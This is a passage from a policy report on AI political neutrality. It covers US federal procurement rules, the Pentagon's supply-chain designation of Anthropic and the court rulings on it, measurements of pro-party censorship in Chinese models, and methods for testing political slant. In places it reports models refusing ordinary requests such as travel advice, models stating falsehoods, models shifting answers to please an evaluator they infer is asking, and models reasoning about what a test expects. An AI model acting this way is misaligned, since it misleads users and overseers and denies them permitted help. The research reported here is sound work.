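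The templates also include a procedure for disputed answers. Suppose an officer asks a chatbot for a history of a military campaign, thinks the reply is slanted, and reports it. The department sends the contractor written notice of an apparent violation, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk. If the contractor fails to take the corrective action the contract requires, the department can treat the failure as a breach of a material term. The department, as the customer, makes the first judgment about whether a reply was slanted.

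### Anthropic and the limits on military use

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disagreed over what the military could use Claude for. Their dispute has attracted far more attention than any of these clauses, and people sometimes describe it as part of the campaign against "woke AI". But OMB's two principles cover a model's answers, and a model could satisfy both while its developer still prohibited certain uses.

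Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later said in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

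After talks broke down, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the government would stop doing business with Anthropic. Between then and 3 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

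The "any lawful" licence that GSA published on 6 March clearly resembles the Pentagon's demand. But GSA had circulated an earlier draft in January, so the clause as a whole was not a response to the public break.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the wider ban in late March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in that case, section 3252 of the defence code, defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Lin held that a supplier enforcing its contract's limits in good faith does not fit that definition. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights, and called the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim".

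The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In April, during what it called an active military conflict, the court refused to suspend the designation. It considered a mostly financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage how the department obtains vital technology. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

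The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. They accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Their central worry, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, was that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because of limits inside the model. They rejected the free-speech claim because, they found, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

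Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product is not such a threat. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's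 Case Next?*, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample. The designation stands in the meantime.

The majority's reasoning could affect political opinions, though the dispute wasn't about them. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation whatever the motive, then training it to favour a political view might count too. The Pentagon would still have to show a risk to national security. But the penalty would be much heavier than losing one contract over a slanted answer, because a supply chain designation also keeps a company out of other contractors' defence work.

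### What a government may ask of its suppliers

The administration's argument starts with the government as a customer. Agencies set performance requirements for the trucks and software they buy, and an official who relies on a model's summary of a law or a historical event needs it to be accurate. Executive Order 14319 gives the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Its developer had tuned it to put a social goal ahead of accuracy, and an agency could reasonably refuse to pay for such a model.

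The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. OMB's guidance is fairly mild, since it relies on disclosure, gives vendors a chance to correct problems and doesn't require them to reveal a model's parameters. It leaves people much freer than China's rules do to build and publish a model the government dislikes.

Supporters of the Pentagon make a related argument about control. After the April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that authority over military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the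 work and then keeps control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason to end a contract or choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid every defence contractor from dealing with the company, which is what the government first tried to do.

The most practical objection to the neutrality rules is that they are vague. OMB's memorandum doesn't define "ideological dogma," and the order's only example comes from one side of American politics. A vendor might reasonably conclude that an answer sympathetic to affirmative action is riskier than a hostile one, even though a neutral standard would treat the two alike. GSA hasn't disclosed its tests, so vendors can't tell whether it checks for slant in both directions. They have to guess now what counts as neutral, whether or not anyone can define or measure neutrality well enough to enforce it. A later administration could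 also apply the same words to different dogmas.

The strength of the free-speech objection depends on whether the condition affects speech outside the government's purchase. The First Amendment gives the government wide freedom to choose what it buys, but less freedom to use its money to control what a recipient says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups must adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive funds for fighting AIDS, because the rule governed their speech outside the funded work. By that standard, a requirement that the model an agency uses give neutral answers would probably be constitutional. The requirement is more doubtful if a vendor can meet it only by changing what its model tells private customers. The Anthropic rulings don't settle this, since they concern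 a company's refusal of contract terms and its public criticism, and the two courts reached different conclusions even about those.

How much federal terms affect other customers' chatbots depends partly on how a developer meets them. A developer can write a separate system prompt for federal customers at little cost and leave the public version unchanged. Large models are expensive to train, though, so developers usually sell variants of one model to all their customers. The October clause calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy, and a company that changed its training to comply would probably do so once, for all customers. Other customers would benefit if the change only made the model more accurate. But it could also make the model avoid subjects that might annoy a federal official, and those customers would have no contract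 terms showing the reason.

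## How closely Chinese models follow the official line

Chinese chatbots refuse political questions more often than American ones. When they answer, they more often repeat the official line, meaning the Chinese Communist Party's position on a question at a given date. Academics, companies and a US government agency have measured the gap, and their estimates differ widely. In the newest tests, some Chinese models criticise the government, at least in English.

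### Refusals and wrong answers

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University compared four Chinese models with five American ones in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, tested in 2023, and DeepSeek, tested in 2025. The American models were two versions of Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models.

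Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so they normally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

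The Chinese and American models differed less in accuracy. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek did worst, at about 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the range of 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the study. BaiChuan's figure may be low partly because it seldom answered.

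Some of the wrong answers disputed the question. Others left out the main point, as when a model described how China manages the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall. One model invented a false identity for Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, describing him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Models also make mistakes about politicians because they lack the relevant information, so censorship may not explain all of these errors. The Austrian state of Vorarlberg has an assistant for its civil servants, VOKI, which runs on a Chinese model. Krone's *Ländle-KI verbreitet munter chinesische Propaganda* reports that VOKI assigned a former governor of the state to the wrong party, a mistake in which the Chinese government probably had no interest.

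Pan and Xu tried to rule out other explanations. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training text is not the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank a great deal on 30 less sensitive questions about matters that the government lets people discuss. If weaker engineering or different customers were the cause, the gap should have appeared on those questions too.

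ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. Its earlier release might explain its openness, but its academic origins might explain it just as well.

Pan and Xu's study is observational, so it can't show that regulation caused the refusals, and they accept that training text and engineering choices may explain part of the gap. They also disclose that they own shares in American technology companies, and say this didn't affect their work. A bigger limitation today is that three of the four Chinese models date from 2023.

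### Newer tests

The US government began publishing its own measurements in September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the test used 190 open-ended questions and found censorship in both English and Chinese.

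CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by counting how many party talking points on a list for each question the model's answer agreed with. In Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26% of the points on average, roughly the same as the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested. The average was 7% in English, and the effect was minimal in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

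CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a contest between American and "adversary AI". Still, an agency determined to make Chinese models look bad would have had little reason to publish Kimi's mild scores in English, Spanish and Arabic.

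The least favourable recent results come from a benchmark that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), Aleph Alpha hand-picked 967 questions on topics that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and the Tiananmen protests, and put them to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its grading system classed each answer as balanced, a statement of the party's position, an evasion or a refusal. Between 17% and 41% of the answers were balanced, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

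For comparison, the French model Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 70% of the time. The fact that an American model fell short on 30% of the questions suggests that the test is strict, so propaganda can't explain all the failures of a Chinese model that falls short on 60% or 80%.

Aleph Alpha also has a commercial reason to stress the difference. According to cash.ch's *Aleph Alpha*, the company sells "sovereign" AI to public authorities and industry, and customers who distrust Chinese models are natural buyers. But it published its method and sample answers, so others can check the grading.

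Vals AI, a company that tests models, reached a more mixed result two weeks later. It put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to at least 25 models from six countries, in five languages (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Some questions were factual, while others asked for opinions or moral judgements. Each model received a "pro-China lean" score between −1 and +1.

The Chinese models varied widely. When the company asked GLM-5.3 Flash in English whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited evidence from the United Nations and others. Ozerov's main chart, which appears to list models from most to least pro-China, starts with DeepSeek's R1 and ends with the American model Grok 4.7, but Chinese and non-Chinese models are mixed in between. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, is listed before four Chinese ones, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is listed after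 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Ozerov also found that most recent Chinese models, with the exception of DeepSeek, rarely refuse and often endorse the official position instead. This would be expected if companies were training for the Chinese standards, which limit refusals, but the tests can't confirm that this is the reason. A study that counts only refusals would now miss most of the effect.

Vals AI doesn't sell a rival model, so it has less at stake than Aleph Alpha, but it tests models and therefore benefits from worry about Chinese ones. The same is true of LatticeFlow AI, whose press release *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) announced that political bias had intensified and that the company had a framework to measure it.

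### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement is about scoring. Suppose a model is asked 100 sensitive questions and refuses 60, gives the official line on 10 and answers the other 30 with well-supported criticism of the government. The table shows how this model would score under different rules, assuming the Vals AI score is a simple average in which a pro-China answer counts as +1 and a critical one as −1.

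| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of refusals, as Pan and Xu count them | 60% |
| Share of balanced answers, as Aleph Alpha counts them | 30% at most |
| Vals AI's lean, with each refusal counted as 0 | −0.20 |
| Vals AI's lean, with refusals left out | −0.50 |
| Vals AI's lean, with each refusal counted as +1 | +0.40 |

The same transcript could support a headline about heavy censorship or one about a surprisingly critical Chinese model, depending on how refusals are treated. Vals AI's website lets readers switch between the three ways of treating them, which is useful because none is obviously right. A refusal keeps information from the user but doesn't tell them anything false.

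The testers also disagree about what counts as pro-China. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI counted narratives that were inaccurate or misleading. Vals AI's broader definition includes any answer that agrees with an official position or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Under that definition, a model could presumably score as pro-China for accurately crediting the government with a fall in poverty.

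The language of the question also affects how favorably models describe China's leaders and institutions. *Model Audit*, a follow-up to the work of Waight and colleagues, extends their finding about GPT-3.5 to newer commercial models. A judge compared each model's answers in Chinese and English and picked the more favorable one. The judge picked the Chinese answer more often for every model in the audit, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

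But Ozerov found that the difference between languages was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones, and Kimi's drop from 26% to 7% fits that. Pan and Xu found that language mattered much less than where a model came from, but they counted refusals, mostly in older models, so both findings may be right. A company preparing for a Chinese inspection probably writes most of its test questions in Chinese, so its training may affect the model's English answers less.

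A model's answers may also depend on cues about who is asking. Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to infer which country's perspective to take, and tested this with a system prompt that placed the model at a company in a particular country. Answers generally became less pro-China when the prompt named the United States, and some models were more favourable to China when it named mainland China. One sentence about the employer could change a model's political answers, so a test without that sentence measures only one of several possible results.

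When Vals AI forced the models to answer yes or no, their scores also changed, sometimes substantially, and the models were much more likely to reason about what answer the test expected.

A chatbot on a company's website can behave differently from the same model on a user's own computer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how DeepSeek's chatbot erased an answer live on the screen. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot respond to certain questions by suggesting a change of topic and then deleting the conversation. They gathered their main data through programming interfaces, so their refusal rates don't include such deletions. Users of the public chatbots probably met more censorship than those rates show.

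### Where the behaviour sits

An answer that disappears halfway through is good evidence of a filter, because the model had already begun to write it. Chinese regulators have asked for better filters. In 2025 they ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in a report quoted by Pan and Xu, they credited the companies 360 and DeepInsight with blocking political and pornographic content more accurately. They also praised BaiChuan for dropping questionable data sources, so the campaign covered training text as well.

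Chinese models can apparently follow the official line even when users download them and run them without the developer's filters. VOKI, the AI assistant of the Austrian state of Vorarlberg, uses a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that runs on the state's own servers. When civil servants asked it about the Tiananmen massacre, it replied that it couldn't provide information that China classes as sensitive, as Bezirksjournal's *Vorarlberger Landes-KI verweigerte Antworten zu Tiananmen-Massaker wegen chinesischem Sprachmodell* reports. No Alibaba filter stood between the model and the user, so the refusal almost certainly came from the model's parameters. This is consistent with the Chinese standard, which tests a model's unfiltered answers.

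It is harder to tell which stage of training produced this behavior. The best clue comes from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), who study open-weight Chinese models as natural examples of AI that states falsehoods. One member of the team works for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, but the study's purpose is to test ways of detecting lies and making models more honest. They found that Qwen3 models often make false statements about Falun Gong or Tiananmen, but not always.

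If a model sometimes gets the facts about Tiananmen right, and not by luck, then it learned them in pre-training and later training taught it to withhold them. That suggests post-training is the main cause, at least for famous events that the non-Chinese web covers in depth. The cause could be different for obscure events. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little trace of many protests in Chinese text. A model may never have learned about those protests, in which case prompting could not elicit the facts.

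Post-training can affect answers well beyond the questions a company trained on. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), found that on sensitive questions about other countries, Kimi switched to the Chinese party's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. In an example from Aleph Alpha, Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States with a fairly balanced description, then ended by defending China's way of managing the internet. A list of banned keywords would not add such a defense. The model has learned a way of talking about politics and applies it unprompted, though it could have picked up some of the phrases from state media in its training text.

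### How far developers can remove it

Developers outside China have retrained Qwen models to make them less pro-China, with partial success. Ozerov found that some of these versions lean less toward China and endorse fewer official positions, but that the original model's views "can still creep out". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance embedded in them, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*.

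Vorarlberg says it has fixed VOKI, but the press accounts don't explain how. An operator could do this with a new system prompt or a few hundred training examples about Tiananmen, but the patched model might still give the official line on subjects no journalist had asked about. Vorarlberg also points out that it isn't tied to any one model. Switching to a different model is more reliable than patching the current one, for users who are able to switch.

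Traces of the official line can also appear in models that no Chinese company made. Aleph Alpha found the official line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek and Qwen models had written about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in that model's later training. If those examples are the cause, a tiny amount of text had a large effect. Jarvis AI rightly treats this explanation as Aleph Alpha's interpretation, since ordinary Chinese web text could produce some of the same answers. Training the model again without the 3,500 examples would test it.

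On this evidence, the official line is harder to remove than a filter, which an operator can switch off in a minute, but easier to remove than a fact about the world that the model absorbed from across its training data. Retraining weakens it considerably, but none of these tests shows a retrained model that has lost it altogether. To prove that, a developer would have to test many languages and topics.

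### From answers to actions

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, will seldom get a direct question about politics. It will mostly edit code, sort complaints or compare bids, and any political leaning would have to show in the choices it makes while doing that work.

Vals AI ran Chinese models inside two coding harnesses, which are software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The models typically refused less, endorsed fewer official positions and leaned less towards China than they did outside a harness. One possible reason is that a harness surrounds the question with technical instructions, so it no longer resembles the chats in which the model learned how to answer political questions. If so, the training has less effect in unfamiliar settings. This was a step towards testing agents, but the test still consisted of political questions, so it doesn't show that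 the agents acted impartially.

In some routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. Ozerov also tested decision models, which return a quick label or probability for automated processes, and found that they assign high probabilities to some pro-China positions. If a website used one to flag false claims in readers' comments, it might hide every comment that calls Taiwan a country, and readers couldn't object to the model's answer because they would never see it.

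Overcautious training can also interfere with tasks that have no political content. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions near it praise Mao Zedong. An agent booking a holiday might drop the visit from the itinerary without explaining why.

These are side effects of training a model to speak carefully, and they are far from showing that a model would work for the party's interests. Testing that would require giving an agent a long task in which the party's interests conflict with the user's, then watching what it does. Today's models seem unlikely to be firmly committed to the party, because they seem to have learned to adjust their answers to their audience. Kimi follows the official line much less in English than in Chinese, and many models soften it when they believe they work for an American company.

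The Chinese standard gives companies little reason to look further, because it has no test of what a model does as an agent.

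## What political neutrality in a model could mean

The American directives call for neutral models without saying how to recognise one, and people use the word "neutral" in at least four senses:

- Abstention: the model gives no opinion of its own.
- Balance: it gives each side equal room.
- Evidence: it follows the evidence wherever that points.
- User choice: it takes whatever slant the user asks for.

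The table applies these senses to three questions. The climate question is factual but politically charged, and the question about murderers is purely about values. The wording of the college question already favors one side, since few people would say they oppose academic freedom. The Washington Post asked chatbots the college question in a 2026 test, according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong.

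| Sense | Is climate change caused by human activity? | Do murderers deserve to die? | Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Declines to say | Declines to say | Declines to choose |
| Balance | Gives believers and doubters similar space | Sets out the case for retribution and the case against | Makes the best case for public control and for university control |
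| Evidence | Yes, it is the main cause of recent warming | Cannot answer from evidence alone | Describes how colleges set courses and what happens when governments step in |
| User choice | Argues the doubters' case if asked | Argues for whichever view the user wants | Accepts the wording, because the user chose it |

Balance and evidence conflict on the climate question, because an answer that gave doubters half the space would mislead the reader about what scientists think. Evidence is less useful on the question about murderers, because facts about deterrence and wrongful convictions bear on whether a state should execute people but not on what a murderer deserves. An answer presented as following from the evidence would rest partly on a value the model had added.

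Even when a question is factual, someone has to decide what to measure. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, describes a hospital algorithm that gave Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients because it predicted patients' costs rather than how sick they were. She objects that the administration treats attempts to correct such results as ideological interference with the truth. Correcting the hospital algorithm removed the racial gap and helped hospitals give more effective care.

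Testers disagree about whether to reward a model for abstaining from political questions. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Washington think tank Brookings gave chatbots two political quizzes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Someone who values abstention would call that neutral, but OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists refusing a political question without a valid reason as one of five kinds of bias.

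User choice conflicts with treating all users alike. If a model argued for the death penalty with supporters and against it with opponents, all of them would get what they wanted, but they might also become surer of what they already believed. Loaded wording raises a similar problem. OpenAI counts it as bias if a model amplifies or belittles the political stance in a question, so a good answer to the college question has to correct the wording without scolding the user.

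Vought's memorandum mixes these senses. Its truth-seeking principle is about evidence, its demand for a nonpartisan tool suggests abstention or balance, and its exception for judgments that users request lets users choose. Developers mix them too, but try to specify when each applies. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be accurate about facts, to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, to avoid offering unsolicited opinions, and to make the best case for most views on request. This division is sensible, but someone has to decide which questions have a consensus answer, and political opponents often disagree about that.

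### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no model can fully achieve it, for these reasons:

1. Every answer to a political question takes some position. Even a commitment to neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility.
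2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political view.
3. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden.
5. The people who write training text and rate answers have biases. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular conversation.

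The point about tolerance and civility is correct, but it rules out only neutrality between all values. An agency that wants a model to treat Republican and Democratic tax plans alike can accept a model that favours civility. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the view that a narrower neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance.

The lack of a neutral point is a good objection to a model that presents moderate opinions as neutral. It is a weaker objection to a model that only sets out other people's arguments, although that model still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Fisher and colleagues take the idea of reasonable pluralism from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

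Whether a model's refusal to answer favours the stronger side depends on the question. Refusing to tell members of a minority their legal rights helps anyone who wants to violate those rights. It is hard to see which party gains when a model refuses to say how it would vote.

Neutrality is hard to prove, but testers can partly get around this by comparing a model's answers to two opposite requests, which doesn't require them to know anyone's motives. The technical problem, that training leaves some bias in the model, is probably the hardest to avoid in practice. But this applies to current training methods, and it doesn't establish how much bias will remain.

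Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A single answer can refuse, sidestep the question, present all reasonable views or be labelled as biased. A whole system can give every user the same answer, mirror each user's views or disclose its leanings. A market can offer many models with different biases. All eight have drawbacks. For example, a refusal is clear and safe but doesn't inform the user, while an answer that covers every view can be long and can make weak claims look respectable.

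A model that learns to refuse more often becomes more neutral by one standard and less by another. Such conflicts among the eight methods are a fair objection to any single ranking of models by neutrality. Testers can still rank two models when one does worse by every standard they care about. They can also measure progress on a standard they have stated in advance, such as equal effort for both parties' supporters.

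### How testers measure slant

Outside testers most often use political quizzes written for people. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three questionnaires to 26 models and placed about 96% of them in the libertarian-left quadrant. Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, but they force a model to choose from a list, which users seldom do. They also may not predict how a model performs a task. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas a left-wing person would more likely make the opposite mistake.

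A quiz result also depends on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on questions from Pew, a survey organisation, and compared their answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. Beginning the question with "As a conservative Republican" lowered that share to between 14% and 43%, while introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%.

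Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When that person gave no introduction, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer in 75% of cases. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the models score as left-leaning partly because they adapt their answers to please a researcher they presume is left-leaning. That is plausible, but when asked what the person wants to hear, the models might also just repeat their own favoured answer. Either way, the models have no fixed position that a single quiz could reveal.

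Other changes to the prompt can also shift a model's political stance. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues under several kinds of prompt. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, and changing the language of the prompt shifted it most effectively.

Another approach is to let users judge. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models, then had Americans compare the answers side by side and rate their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral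 and OpenAI's the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that raters perceived.

Agreement between the parties is this study's greatest strength because it makes the result hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But people might see a correct answer about the climate as left-wing, so a developer who trained a model only for good ratings could make it less truthful. The study limits this problem by mostly using topics where the dispute is over values.

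The laboratories' own tests are closer to how people use chatbots. Anthropic uses paired prompts, which are requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Its 2025 test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were equally detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%.

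Anthropic thus used one of its own models to grade its own models against competitors. When it used GPT-5 as a second grader on a sample, the two agreed 92% of the time. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one response was polite but didn't do what the user asked. The test conditions also favoured some models, because Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5 might have done better with similar instructions.

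To test its models for political bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that ranged from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. It used GPT-5 thinking to grade the answers for five kinds of bias on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the most biased of which, o3, scored 0.138. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show political bias, but that figure covers every response, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles politics. Brookings adds that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test.

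OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal questions moved its models furthest from objectivity, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative users moved models more. Both findings can be true because OpenAI measures distance from an objective answer. If a model already leans left, some conservative questions may move it back towards the middle without reducing its measured objectivity.

### The Washington Post's test

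In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model gave 30 answers, so one answer changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

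The chatbots had to answer in at most 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old's schoolwork. The LessWrong critique repeated the experiment with two of the models and removed these conditions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | Similar | 38.0% |
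| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no to that, so answering no is poor evidence of a left-wing slant. A question was kept only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

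That doesn't show GPT-5.5 is unbiased, because a model can describe both sides and still always prefer the same one. The critique's author had newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic check the final set of answers for any leftward preference, and these graders found one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. So GPT-5.5 did fairly well at balance but badly at abstention. The author is openly critical of the Trump administration and relied on graders made by the two companies whose models were being tested, but published the code and data and checked a sample by hand.

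These tests suggest that most American models lean left by default, though the results differ on how far. Gemini ranked at or near the most balanced end in the user ratings, the paired prompts and the Washington Post's count, even though these used different methods and tested different versions. Results for single products are less reliable. Arya, which Gab built to be conservative, was the most conservative model in Brookings's quizzes, but in the Washington Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

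### How xAI steered Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed its chatbot's politics deliberately and in public. In July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it, and Brookings reports that the next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

Around the same time, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased, Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July. Some of Grok's later answers were so offensive that xAI withdrew changes. On 12 July, xAI added a system prompt that required Grok's answers to come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (quoted in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 2026).

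The New York Times measured the effect with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by applying xAI's old system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

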